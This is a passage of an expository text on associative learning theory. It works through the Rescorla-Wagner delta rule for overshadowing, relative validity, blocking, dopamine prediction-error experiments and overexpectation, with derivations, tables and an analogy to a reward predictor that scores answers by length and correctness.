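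A cue can also recover from overshadowing without further training of its own. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) trained a compound and then extinguished the stronger cue by presenting it repeatedly without the outcome, and responding to the overshadowed cue recovered. In another of their experiments, an overshadowed cue blocked responding to a new cue only after they had extinguished the cue it had been trained with.

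Under the delta rule, extinguishing the companion cue should have left the overshadowed cue unchanged, because the weight of an absent cue doesn't change. The animals may have learned more about the overshadowed cue than their responses showed, or they may have revised what they had learned about it while it was absent. Either way, weak responding to a cue does not prove that the cue has little credit.

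### Relative validity

In ordinary overshadowing, a cue has the same companion on every trial. In 1968, Allan Wagner, Frank Logan, Karl Haberlandt and Thomas Price studied a cue whose companion varied between trials. *Separate Training Influences Relative Validity* (Mehta, Dumont and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. Rats received a light, X, together with one of two tones, A or B. For one group, shock followed every XA trial and no XB trial. For the other group, shock followed half of the trials of each type.

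In both groups, half of the X trials therefore ended in shock. But the rats responded less to X when A was the better signal for shock than when neither tone was informative. Other researchers have since found this effect, called relative validity, in pigeons and people.

A learner with a separate error for each cue would give X the same credit in both groups, because X had the same history in both. The result therefore favours a rule in which cues affect what the animal learns about one another. Psychologists widely cite the Rescorla-Wagner model as the explanation, but the model's shared error alone does not produce the result.

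Suppose all saliences are equal, all weights start at zero, and the outcome has a value of 1. Every trial includes X and one of the two tones, A or B, and both cues present receive the same correction. The weight of X therefore always equals the sum of the weights of A and B.

In the group where A signals shock, X and A must add up to 1, and X and B must add up to 0. So A equals 1 − X and B equals −X, and

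X = (1 − X) + (−X), which gives X = 1/3

In the other group, each compound settles at 0.5 on average. A and B each equal 0.5 − X, and

X = 2(0.5 − X), which again gives X = 1/3

Tone A has more credit when it signals shock, so X gains less on the trials with A. But B then becomes a conditioned inhibitor, which lowers the prediction on the unshocked trials, so X loses less credit there. These two effects cancel throughout training, so the average weight of X is the same in both groups after any number of trials. Changing the salience of X would affect both groups equally. If A were more salient than B, X would end with a lower weight in the group where A signals shock, but swapping the tones for half the rats would remove this difference.

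Now suppose that learning is twice as fast on trials with shock as on trials without it. The final weights stay the same in the group where A signals shock, because the learner predicts the outcome of each compound perfectly. In the other group, each compound now settles at 2/3, as a single cue with the same outcomes would. The weight of X then satisfies X = 2(2/3 − X), so X = 4/9.

| Group | Learning rates | X | A | B |
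|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signals shock | Equal | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Neither tone informative | Equal | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A signals shock | Twice as fast with shock | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Neither tone informative | Twice as fast with shock | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

With the faster learning rate for shock, the model predicts the effect that Wagner and his colleagues found. Mehta and colleagues describe the model with unequal rates, but they explain the effect by competition: X loses credit to A in one group, and in the other it gains more than either tone because shock follows it twice as often. The model predicts no difference between the groups when the rates are equal, even though the same reasoning would seem to apply. The explanation therefore depends on unequal rates as well as the shared error, and the evidence for unequal rates is mixed.

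### Do animals learn faster from reward than from its absence?

Harris, Andrew and Livesey (2012), in *The content of compound conditioning*, note that Rescorla and Wagner assumed slower learning on unrewarded trials, partly to explain relative validity. They also cite Rescorla's 2002 experiments, which compared the rates of conditioning and extinction and found this difference. But their own results fit the Rescorla-Wagner model only if the two rates are equal.

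In the first experiment, sixteen rats learned which signals preceded a food pellet. A compound of A and B always ended with food, B alone and C alone each did so half the time, and D alone did so a quarter of the time. After 34 days of training, in which A had never occurred without food, the experimenters began to present A alone on a few unrewarded test trials.

If each presentation counts as one trial and learning is equally fast with and without food, B and C settle at 0.5. The compound settles at 1, which leaves 0.5 for A. If learning is twice as fast with food as without it, B and C settle at 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for A. Under the same assumption, D settles at 0.4, so the rats should respond less to A than to D, even though D led to food only a quarter of the time.

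Harris and colleagues measured how often the rats put their heads into the food tray. The average response rates were 0.74 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.68 for C, with no significant difference between A and either of the others. The rats responded significantly more to A than to D. Two more experiments used other reward rates for B, and again the rats responded to A about as often as to a separate cue whose reward rate equalled the compound's rate minus B's.

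This is good evidence that B's credit limits what A can gain, but it does not support the unequal rates that explain relative validity. The ratio could depend on the procedure. Food may also differ from shock, but that cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because Robin Murphy, Andy Baker and Nathalie Fouquet, whose work Mehta and colleagues review, also found relative validity in rats trained with food.

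Harris and colleagues describe another problem with giving up the unequal learning rates. Some versions of the model update the weights continuously during a signal that lasts many seconds. Most of that time passes without food, so the weights would hardly rise unless the model learned slowly from the absence of food. The researchers also note that their results fit a different kind of theory, in which animals learn the rate of reward directly.

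Another experiment by Murphy and colleagues raises a problem that no choice of learning rates can solve. They gave X three companions, A, B and C, and presented XC twice as often as each of the other compounds. In the first group only XC led to food, in the second only XA and XB did, and in the third every compound did half the time. As before, the weight of X equals the sum of its companions' weights, so it settles at 1/4 in the first group and 1/2 in the second. These values do not depend on the learning rates for reward and non-reward, because each compound in those groups always has the same outcome. But the rats responded about equally to X in the first two groups, and more in the third.

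Mehta and colleagues made a similar test by changing what rats learned about the companions. All their rats had trials on which food followed XA but not XB, and trials with another cue, Y, that gave either A or B a positive or negative weight. If food follows YA but not Y alone, A must have a weight of 1 and X a weight of 0. If food follows Y alone but not YA, A must have a weight of −1, and X must reach 2 to predict the food on XA trials. When the extra trials involve B instead, the predicted weight of X is −1 if B is positive and 1 if B is negative. None of these weights depends on the saliences or the two learning rates. The rats responded less to X when its companion had received positive training, as the model predicts. However, Pearce's theory of learning about whole compounds fitted the results better, and so did a theory in which animals compare cues only when they respond.

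## Blocking: how earlier learning keeps credit from a new cue

Two cues that enter training together divide the credit in proportion to their saliences. But in a blocking experiment, the learner first trains on one cue alone until that cue predicts the reward, then trains on the familiar cue and a new one together, with the same reward. The new cue gains little credit, even though the reward follows it every time.

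### The blocking index

Suppose the reward predictor first trains on requests for stories, which have no correct answer, and every long story earns a reward of 1. Length (L) is present on these trials and correctness (C) is absent. If L starts with a weight of zero and changes at rate a, each trial leaves a fraction 1 − a of the error. After p trials,

w_L = 1 − (1 − a)^p

The predictor then trains on factual questions, where every answer is long and correct and again earns 1. The error on the first of these is only (1 − a)^p. If C changes at the same rate as L, the two cues divide this error equally, and after t compound trials

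w_C = ½ (1 − a)^p [1 − (1 − 2a)^t]

A predictor that had skipped the stories would start the factual questions with an error of 1. Its formula for C is the same without the factor (1 − a)^p, so a blocked C has that fraction of its control value after any number of compound trials. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, a comparison of conditioning models with the memory of certain neural networks, subtracts this fraction from 1 to get a blocking index:

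blocking index = 1 − (1 − a)^p

An index of 0 means no blocking, and an index of 1 means C gains nothing. With a rate of 0.3, the index and the final weights depend on the number of stories as follows.

| Trials with L alone | Blocking index | Final weight of C | Final weight of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.120 | 0.880 |
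| 8 | 0.942 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Making C more salient increases its share of the remaining error, but it also does so in the control condition. If C changes twice as fast as L, it settles at 0.038 after eight stories and at 0.667 without them, and the index is still 0.942. Only the familiar cue's learning rate and the length of its training affect the index.

The derivation assumes that each cue has the same input value in the compound as it has alone. Some programs instead rescale every input so that the squares of its values add up to 1. Each cue in a two-cue compound then has the value 0.71, so L contributes only 0.67 to the prediction after eight stories, and a third of the reward is again unpredicted. The index falls to 0.67, close to the 0.672 that Qiao measured in a simulation with rescaled compounds. With this coding, the index cannot exceed 0.71, however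 long the learner trains on L alone.

### Order or data

After eight stories, the predictor settles at 0.03 for C and 0.97 for L. Equal weights of 0.5 would fit the factual answers just as well. This is blocking by order, because the order of training decides between these solutions as long as the later data contain only the compound. If the compound trials come first, both cues rise to 0.5. The stories that follow raise L to 1 and leave C at 0.5, because C is absent. Some other learning rules revise absent cues and can produce "backward" blocking in this case. Training C first would block L equally well, and some training methods deliberately train one cue first to keep credit from an unwanted one.

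Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly on each trial in addition to the usual error correction, slowly removes blocking by order. Suppose a program removes a thousandth of each weight per trial once the compound trials begin. The shared error changes C and L by the same amount, so it cannot affect the difference between them. Decay shrinks that difference by the same fraction as the weights, while the error corrections keep the sum close to 1. The difference starts at 0.94 and halves about every 700 trials, so C reaches 0.07 after 100 compound trials, 0.33 after 1,000 and 0.50 after 5,000. Decay only brings the predictor to the even split it would have reached without the stories, and does not favour the intended cue.

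The result is different if rewarded stories remain in the mix. L must then predict 1 both alone and together with C, so the only solution is a weight of 0 for C. This is blocking by data, and it does not depend on the starting weights. Suppose factual answers and stories alternate from the beginning, with both weights starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.3. C rises to 0.36 by the second factual answer, because L does not yet predict the whole reward. The stories continue to raise L until L and C together predict more than 1, after which the factual answers lower both weights. C falls to 0.13 after ten factual answers and to about 0.03 after twenty.

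C therefore has about the same weight in both cases, but the weight means something different in each. In the mixed data, long answers earn 1 whether or not they are correct, so a weight of 0 is the right conditional contrast. In the later data of the ordered case, every long answer is correct, so we can't learn from those data whether correctness matters.

Shuffling the stories and factual answers together would still leave correctness blocked, by the data rather than by the order of training. Training afresh on the factual answers alone would give correctness half the credit, as would decay, given enough trials. Adding a cue that marks stories would also help, because part of the reward for stories could then be credited to that cue. Starting from zero weights, training on the shuffled data would then give a weight of 2/3 to length and 1/3 each to correctness and the story cue.

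### Kamin's experiments

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured how much a signal for shock reduced hungry rats' bar-pressing for food. Once the rats pressed steadily, they received four three-minute signals a day, each ending in a half-second shock. The signal was a noise, a light, or both. Kamin divided the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. This suppression ratio is 0.50 if the signal has no effect and 0 if the rat stops pressing.

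Each group then received the light alone, without shock. The table gives the median ratio on the first such test. Two of the groups come from a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*.

| Training, with a shock on every trial | Suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| 8 compound | .05 |
| 16 noise, then 8 compound | .45 |
| 24 noise | .44 |
| 8 compound, then 16 noise | .25 |
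| 4 noise, then 8 compound | .26 |
| 16 noise, then 24 compound | .45 |

Eight compound trials were enough to make the light suppress pressing almost completely. Rats trained earlier with the noise reacted to the light after the same eight trials like rats that had never experienced it with shock. Tripling the number of compound trials made no difference. Four earlier noise trials produced partial blocking, as the formula implies. When Kamin swapped the cues, earlier training with the light blocked the noise.

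The fourth group, which had the same trials as the blocked group in the opposite order, fits the delta rule less well. The rule predicts that these rats should suppress as much as the first group, because noise trials cannot change the weight of an absent light. They suppressed clearly less, with a ratio of .25 compared with .05. Kamin attributed this to the four days between the last compound trial and the test, based on further control groups. The delay makes the comparison with the blocked rats more convincing, because the blocked rats had received the compound more recently and still suppressed less than the fourth group.

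Kamin first explained blocking by selective attention. But across 153 rats, the median suppression ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 when he first added the light, so the rats must have detected the light, at least on that trial. In another experiment, Kamin gave rats 16 noise trials with shock. He then gave one group the compound and another the noise alone, both without shock. On the second unshocked trial, the ratio was .31 with the compound and .02 with the noise alone, so the first group had learned from a single trial that the added light meant safety.

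The delta rule explains why rats that received the noise and light together without shock stayed more afraid of the noise than rats that received the noise alone. Without a shock, the error is large and negative, so the light acquires a negative weight and takes up part of the correction that would otherwise fall on the noise. With a learning rate of 0.3, eight unshocked trials reduce the weight of the noise from 1 to 0.5 in the compound group but to 0.06 in the noise-alone group. When both groups received the noise alone on the ninth trial, the suppression ratio was .17 for the compound group and .33 for the other, where a lower ratio means more fear.

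A more sensitive test showed that blocked rats had learned a little about the light. Kamin paired the light alone with shock on four final trials and measured how quickly suppression developed. The median ratio over those trials was .28 for rats given eight compound trials after noise training, and .38 for rats given only noise training. It was also .28 for rats given a single compound trial, so all of the measurable learning came from the first compound trial.

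The delta rule does not quite predict that. After 16 noise trials at a learning rate of 0.3, less than half a per cent of the error remains, too little for one trial to have a visible effect. Kamin proposed that the shock was slightly surprising on the first compound trial because the unfamiliar light had made the rats less certain of it. This fits the rise in the ratio from .02 to .15, but the Rescorla-Wagner equation has no term for this loss of certainty. A new cue enters the sum with a weight of zero, so it does not change the prediction.

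Surprise in Kamin's account differs from novelty. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain that surprise requires a failed expectation, while novelty requires only that something has not occurred before. In Kamin's compound phase, the light was novel, but the shock was not surprising because the animals already expected it.

The timing of the familiar cue also mattered. In one experiment from the companion report, the light lasted 180 seconds and a previously trained noise accompanied it for five of them. The rats learned about the light more slowly when the noise came in the last five seconds, just before the shock, but at the normal rate when it came in the first five. The trial-level equation cannot represent this difference because it treats a cue as either present or absent. The result still supports the equation's central idea, since the noise interfered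 with learning only when it predicted the shock at the moment the shock arrived.

### How a blocked cue can gain credit

A larger reward creates a new error. If the reward rises from 1 to 2 when the compound trials begin after eight stories, the first error is 2 − 0.94 = 1.06. Each cue gains half of this error, so C settles at 0.53 and L at 1.47. C gains substantial credit, but L gains just as much, even though the reward increased only when C was added.

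When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes for the compound trials, the ratio for the light fell from .45 to .14. Rats that received 4 milliamperes throughout had a ratio of .36, which did not differ significantly from .45. Blocking is therefore largely removed when the shock is stronger than the rats had learned to expect from the noise, but a strong shock alone is not enough to prevent it.

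Kamin also found that rats learned more about the light when he added a second shock five seconds after the first on compound trials. This is harder to explain as the effect of a larger reward, because a larger reward should also speed up ordinary conditioning, and rats that received both shocks from the start of training learned no faster than rats that received one. Kamin suggested that the unexpected shock made the rats review what had just happened, though he could not rule out that it made them more alert on later trials.

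C can also gain credit if L loses some. Eight unrewarded trials with L alone reduce L's weight from 0.97 to 0.06 and leave C's at 0.03. When rewarded compound trials resume, the error starts at 0.92 and C's weight rises to 0.49. C needs both the unrewarded L trials and the later compound trials to make this gain. If unrewarded L trials continue among the compound trials, C's weight eventually reaches 1 and L's falls to 0.

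Kamin's results mostly fit this order of events. In the companion report, one group received four noise trials with shock, then twelve without shock, and then the compound. These rats became conditioned to the light about as well as rats with no earlier training. Another group received the twelve unshocked noise trials after the compound and showed no conditioning to the light. Extinguishing the noise revealed no hidden learning, and these rats had no further compound trials in which to learn about the light.

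But when Kamin mixed the two kinds of trial, the result went against the delta rule. After 16 noise trials with shock, the rats received 16 trials that alternated between the compound with shock and the noise without it. Only the light distinguished the trials with shock from those without. With a learning rate of 0.3 on every trial, the delta rule predicts that the light would gain a weight of about 0.6. But the rats did not learn to tell the two kinds of trial apart, and the light alone did not suppress their pressing at all. A group without the earlier noise training did learn to tell them apart, and had a suppression ratio of .13 for the light.

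Slower learning from the absence of shock could explain part of this failure. If the learning rate on unshocked trials were 0.05, the noise would lose so little weight between compound trials that the light's weight would reach only about 0.15. The learner would need many more mixed trials to give the light most of the credit, so someone trying to unblock a cue with counterexamples could stop too early and conclude that counterexamples don't work.

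### Recording and stimulating dopamine neurons

In the blocking experiments above, researchers inferred the shared error from behaviour. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments on midbrain neurons that release dopamine and may carry such an error. Many of these neurons fire in a brief burst when an unexpected reward arrives, but after training they respond to the cue that predicts the reward and hardly respond to the reward itself. Their firing drops if an expected reward does not arrive.

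In 2001, Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons while monkeys learned a blocking task. The monkeys first learned that cue A predicted juice. They then received juice after the compound AX and after a second compound, BY, neither of whose cues had been paired with reward before. X and Y were equally salient physically and were paired with the same amount of juice. When each appeared alone without juice, the monkeys responded more to Y than to X, and the neurons fired strongly to Y but did not respond to X.

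If each cue had its own error, X and Y would have received the same credit, so the neurons' responses reflect what the other cues had already predicted. The response to X at test measures what the monkeys had learned about X, but it does not show that dopamine caused the learning.

Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested the causal claim in 2013. They made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light and placed optical fibres near them. The rats learned that A signalled food, and then received the same food after AX. The researchers stimulated the neurons as the food arrived on the AX trials, when there should have been little error. In a later test without stimulation, the rats responded more to X than blocked rats normally do.

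If the stimulation adds an amount s to the error, the delta rule becomes

δ = r − v + s

If the reward is 1, s is 0.5 and cue A is already fully trained, the weights stop changing when they add up to 1.5, with A at 1.25 and X at 0.25. The equation would be the same if the reward were larger by 0.5, so we can't tell from the extra learning about X whether the stimulation acted as an error or as extra reward. Either way, this learning shows that dopamine activity at the time of reward is enough to give credit to a cue that would otherwise gain little.

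The experiment also bears on the comparator hypothesis, discussed by Nasser and colleagues, that the animal learns about X normally but responds weakly because it compares X with the stronger cue A. Some researchers have found that extensive extinction of A restores responding to X, although Kamin's twelve unshocked noise trials did not. Nasser and colleagues favour a role for the error signal in learning itself, because stimulation during learning affected a later test without stimulation. The comparator hypothesis could still explain the weak response to X in the monkeys.

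Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, caution against treating all dopamine neurons as one error signal. In the recordings that first suggested the idea, 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons behaved like an error signal, and later work found that neurons projecting to different brain areas have different activity patterns. They also point out that experimenters have unblocked cues by reducing the amount of reward or changing its sensory properties, not only by increasing it.

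A delta rule that treats reward as a single number cannot explain all of these results. If the reward shrinks, the error is negative and the new cue should become a conditioned inhibitor. There should be no error if the reward changes in flavour but keeps the same value. The delta rule can handle a change of flavour if it predicts each property of the reward separately, a version that Qiao also describes. The new flavour then produces a positive error and the missing old flavour produces a negative one, so the new cue gains credit for the change.

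### Why some experiments find no blocking

By the time of the companion report, Kamin had tested more than 1,000 rats in over 100 groups. Blocking still occurred when he shortened the signal, when he used a stronger shock throughout, and when the cue was the end of a noise instead of its start. He called it "robust, and easily reproducible". In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents that all failed to produce blocking. They concluded that researchers do not know which conditions blocking requires, not that it never occurs.

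Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that current theories of associative learning do specify such conditions and that the similarity and salience of the cues made the failures predictable. Maes and colleagues disagreed in a rejoinder and argued that experiments should determine the conditions.

The delta rule shows why similarity could matter. Suppose that L and C each have a part of their own and a part in common, as two tones might, and let m be the common part's share of each cue's salience. After complete training with L, the common part has a weight of m. C therefore produces a prediction of m before it has ever accompanied the reward, and the compound trials add nothing. In the control condition, the compound divides the credit among C's own part, L's own part and the common part, which C can use as well. C alone then predicts 1/(2 − m), so

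blocking index = 1 − m(2 − m) = (1 − m)²

The index falls from 1 to 0.64 if the common part has a fifth of the salience, and to 0.25 if it has half. An experimenter could easily miss an effect that small. The shared error still works normally in such a case, but the animal responds to C because it has transferred some of what it learned about L.

C's salience doesn't change the blocking index, but if C is faint, overshadowing leaves it with little credit even in the control group. If C has a tenth of the salience of L, its weight is 0.09 in the control group and 0.005 after eight trials with L alone. The index is 0.942, but the groups differ by less than a tenth of the full reward, and variability in responses may hide that difference.

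In *PALMS*, Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) simulated blocking with a more salient new cue. They copied a design in which rats received 12 pairings of cue A with a mild shock, followed by four of AB and four of CD. In the original experiment, the rats froze less to B than to D, which is the blocking effect. In the simulation, they doubled the salience of both B and D, so that the control cue, D, was as salient as the blocked cue, B.

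With these settings, the Rescorla-Wagner model gives B a weight of about 0.08 and the control cue, D, about 0.19 at the end of compound training. Doubling the salience raises these to about 0.13 and 0.34. B has 39 per cent of the control value in both cases, so blocking is equally strong, although comparing only the two values of B would suggest that it had weakened. The blocking index is 0.61 because 12 trials at these settings leave 39 per cent of the error, whatever the salience of B.

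Fixman and colleagues also simulated a model in which animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted the outcome well. In that model, higher salience barely increased learning about B, because A had gained attention in the first phase, but it considerably increased learning about D, so blocking increased relative to the control. Fixman and colleagues cite experiments that suggest salient cues are less prone to blocking, but neither model shows less blocking when the control cue is equally salient. Soto's appeal to salience is therefore less straightforward, because the predicted effect depends on the model and on which cues the experimenter compares.

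Similarity between the cues is the better explanation for a real loss of blocking, but it cannot explain the 15 failures without evidence of how similar the animals found the cues. Unless m is measured, a theory could be made to fit almost any result by assuming that the cues have more or less in common. Kamin had already suggested that blocking in both directions probably requires cues of similar effectiveness and no transfer between them. He had also tested for transfer and found that rats trained with the light learned about the noise no faster than untrained rats did. Experimenters could repeat that test with other pairs of cues and use the result to predict the amount of blocking before the compound trials begin.

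## Overexpectation: how reward can lower credit

Blocking involves a familiar cue and a new one. If both cues are familiar and each predicts the whole reward, the learner expects too much when they first occur together. It then lowers both weights even though the reward arrives as usual, which psychologists call overexpectation. A learner with a separate error for each cue would change neither weight, because each already matches the reward, so overexpectation directly tests whether the error is shared.

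### From summation to a negative error

Suppose a rat has learned that a tone (A) and a light (B) each precede one food pellet, so each has a weight of 1. When A and B first occur together, a delta-rule learner adds the two weights, which is called summation, and predicts 2 pellets. Only one arrives, so the error is 1 − 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each weight falls to 0.8. The next time A and B occur together, the prediction is 1.6, the error is −0.6, and each weight falls to 0.68. The weights stop falling when they add up to 1.

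If the weights add up to S before the compound trials, and the reward is r, then cue i ends at

wᵢ (end) = wᵢ (start) − (S − r) αᵢ / Σ αⱼ

The table compares two equally salient cues with a pair whose saliences are in the ratio 3 to 1. Both pairs have the same total salience, so the summed prediction falls at the same speed.

| Compound trials completed | Summed prediction | Equal saliences: each cue | 3 to 1: more salient cue | 3 to 1: less salient cue |
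|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The more salient cue ends with a quarter of the credit. It would have ended with three quarters if the two cues had been trained together with both weights starting at zero. Salience makes a weight change faster, so the more salient cue gains more than the other cue when the reward is larger than predicted and loses more when the reward is smaller.

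Reward lowers the weights only if S is greater than r. At a learning rate of 0.1, six rewarded trials with each cue alone bring both weights to 0.47. The compound then predicts 0.94, which is less than the reward of 1, so rewarding it raises both weights slightly. An experimenter who trains the cues too briefly could therefore find no overexpectation even if the animals follow the delta rule exactly.

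The weights settle at different values if the single-cue trials continue. Suppose the reward predictor from earlier sections has no weight for the setting and trains on three equally common kinds of answer: short correct answers, long stories and long correct answers. Each earns 1, the highest mark available. No pair of weights fits all three kinds, so the weights of correctness (C) and length (L) settle at 2/3 each. The predictor then gives 2/3 to answers with one cue and 4/3 to answers with both. More training would not remove these errors, because the predictor adds the weights without the cap that limits the ratings.

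### How a rewarded cue becomes an inhibitor

A cue usually becomes a conditioned inhibitor, meaning that its weight is negative, through trials without reward. Suppose cue A is followed by a reward of 1 when it appears alone, but by no reward when it appears with cue I. To predict both outcomes, A must have a weight of 1 and the two weights must add up to 0, so the weight of I must be −1.

Overexpectation can make a cue inhibitory even when every trial ends in reward. Suppose A and B again have weights of 1 each, and a new cue, X, is added with a weight of 0. The predicted reward is 2, but the actual reward is 1. If the three cues are equally salient, each loses a third of the excess, which leaves A and B at 2/3 and X at −1/3. X has never occurred without the reward, but its presence now lowers the predicted reward. Kremer tested this prediction in rats in 1978, with shock as the outcome,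 and found that a new cue added to two trained cues became inhibitory.

X becomes more strongly negative if the single-cue trials continue. In the scored-answers example, suppose that every long correct answer also contains a list of references, and that no other answer does. Weights of 1 for C, 1 for L and −1 for the references then predict all three kinds of answer perfectly. The negative weight on references cancels the amount by which C and L together exceed the highest mark. If a short correct answer later included references, the predictor would score it at 0, although every previous answer with references had earned full marks.

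Experimenters cannot identify an inhibitor just by presenting it, because an animal's failure to respond could mean either that the cue is inhibitory or that it is not excitatory (Rescorla, 1969). Psychologists use two indirect tests. In a summation test, they present the suspected inhibitor with a separately trained cue and see whether responding falls. In a retardation test, they pair the suspected inhibitor with reward and see whether the animal learns slowly. At a learning rate of 0.2, a neutral cue needs four trials to reach a weight of 0.5, and a cue that starts at −1 needs seven. A cue that starts at −1/3 needs only five, so inhibition from overexpectation may be hard to detect.

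The two tests are more convincing together. A cue that merely distracts the animal could lower responding in a summation test, but it should not be slow to condition, because it attracts attention. In *Excitation and Inhibition in Unblocking*, Holland (1988) used both tests on rats that had received a new cue together with a trained one.

An inhibitor also changes what a new cue can gain. If X enters training with a partner of equal salience whose weight is w, and the pair earns a reward of r, X settles at

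(r − w) / 2

When the reward is 1 and X is trained with a fully trained partner, X stays at 0, which is blocking. With a neutral partner, X ends at 0.5, which is overshadowing. With an inhibitor whose weight is −1, the first error is 2, and X rises to 1 while the inhibitor rises to 0. A new cue gaining more strength when an inhibitor accompanies it is called superconditioning. *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference* describes this effect and credits it to Rescorla.

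A superconditioned cue can end with more credit than the reward is worth. If X is three times as salient as the inhibitor, X gains three quarters of the initial error of 2 and ends at 1.5, while the inhibitor ends at −0.5. When X later appears alone, the learner predicts 1.5 times the largest reward it has received.

### Experiments on overexpectation

Rescorla reported overexpectation in fear conditioning in 1970, two years before he and Wagner published the standard statement of their model. Most later evidence from rats also comes from fear conditioning. Lattal and Nakajima (1998) tested for the effect with food in *Overexpectation in appetitive pavlovian and instrumental conditioning*. Their rats checked the food tray less often during a cue that had been part of a rewarded compound than during an equally familiar cue that had not. They extended the finding to cues that signalled when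 the rats' actions would earn a reward.

Lower responding after compound training has other possible explanations. The animal may have learned about the compound as a whole and may not recognise one of its cues alone, an effect called generalization decrement. Or repeated shocks may have lost some of their effect. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001), in *Recovery from the overexpectation effect*, designed control groups to test these explanations. They gave each of 96 rats six pairings of A with shock, six pairings of B with shock, and six presentations of a third cue, N, without shock. Each rat then received 18 more trials, all with shock, in one of four groups. The predicted weights in the table assume that the first phase brought A and B to their full weights.

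| Cues on the 18 trials | Predicted weight of B |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 |
| N and B | 1 |
| B alone | 1 |
| N alone | 1 |

The test measured how long thirsty rats took to complete five seconds of licking while B was on, since frightened rats lick less. The rats trained with A and B together showed less fear of B than any other group. The group trained with N and B had also moved from a compound to a single cue, so generalization decrement cannot explain the difference. The group trained with B alone had received as many shocks. The comparison with the fourth group is weaker, because it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how slowly each rat licked before B came on.

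Overexpectation also occurs in insects. In *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect*, Terao, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022) trained thirsty crickets with three pairings of an odour with water and, a day later, four pairings of a visual pattern with water. One group then received four compound trials, which paired the odour and pattern together with water. These crickets preferred the odour less than crickets that had received no compound trials. In a second experiment, crickets given the same compound trials also preferred the odour less than controls that had received it with an unfamiliar pattern. The controls had the same number of trials and rewards, so extra exposure to the odour or water could not explain the weaker preference.

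In a third experiment, Terao and colleagues varied the number of compound trials from none to four and found overexpectation after three or four, but not after one or two. This doesn't quite fit the delta rule, which predicts that at least half of the credit lost over four trials should be lost in the first two, because the error is largest on the first compound trial. But the researchers measured only how the crickets divided their time between two odours, which a small loss of credit may not have changed.

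Other experiments have tested the negative error more directly, by interfering with the brain during compound training. Nasser and colleagues describe one by Chang and colleagues, who changed the usual procedure by rewarding the compound with two pellets when each cue alone had earned one. The summed prediction was then correct, and ordinarily neither cue should lose credit. The researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons as the pellets arrived, and in a later test the rats responded less to both cues. This is the counterpart of the experiment in which stimulating dopamine neurons prevented blocking. If silencing subtracts an amount s from the error, the weights stop changing when

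w_A + w_B = 2 − s

so an s of 1 would produce the same weights as a single pellet. As with stimulation, the equation cannot distinguish a false error from a smaller reward.

The summed prediction may depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that carries information about expected outcomes. Takahashi and colleagues inactivated this area in rats, or disconnected it from the midbrain region that contains the dopamine neurons. *Orbitofrontal control of visual cortex gain promotes visual associative learning* reports that either treatment prevents the loss of responding in the overexpectation task. Reward still followed the cues on every trial, so the rats could have detected the mismatch only by comparing the reward with their combined expectation from both cues.

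*Different methods of fear reduction are supported by distinct cortical substrates* reports that drug infusions into the lateral orbitofrontal cortex disrupted overexpectation but not extinction in rats trained with shock. In the delta rule, the two differ only in why the error is negative: the prediction is too high in overexpectation, while the outcome is missing in extinction. The result could fit the delta rule if the orbitofrontal cortex is needed to combine the predictions of several cues, which extinction of a single cue does not require.

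### When predictions do not add up

Overexpectation depends on summation, but animals do not always respond more to a compound than to its parts. In some experiments rats summed almost exactly, responding to a compound of two cues at the same rate as to a third cue whose reward rate equalled the sum of the other two cues' rates. But in *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning in the amygdala central nucleus*, animals responded no more to a compound of two trained cues than to a control compound when each compound first appeared.

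Responding was high to both compounds, so a ceiling could have hidden the difference. An animal that already stays at the food tray for most of a signal cannot double its responding when the predicted reward doubles. A later loss of credit would show that the prediction was too high, even if responding to the compound never rose. A learner that predicted only 1 for the compound would have no error, so its credit would not change.

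One reason for incomplete summation is that the two cues may have a part in common. Let m again be that part's share of each cue's salience, and suppose training alternates between the cues until each predicts 1. The common part gains credit on both kinds of trial but adds to the compound's prediction only once. The compound therefore predicts

2 / (1 + m)

and, after compound training with a reward of 1, each cue alone has lost

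(1 − m) / [(1 + m)(2 − m)]

| Common part's share (m) | First prediction for the compound | Each cue alone after compound training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Similar cues should therefore show less summation and less overexpectation, just as they show less blocking. This could explain some negative results, including one from St. Claire-Smith and Mackintosh (1974), but as with blocking, the explanation requires measuring m.

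Adding may also be the wrong way to combine predictions. If the outcome is a single shock that either occurs or does not, a prediction of 2 makes no sense as a probability. A learner that treats A and B as independent causes, as in Cheng's measure of causal power, would predict a shock with certainty from either cue or both. The shock would then be no surprise after the compound, so neither cue should lose credit. Rats and crickets do respond less to the cues after compound training, which suggests that they add something closer to amounts than to probabilities.

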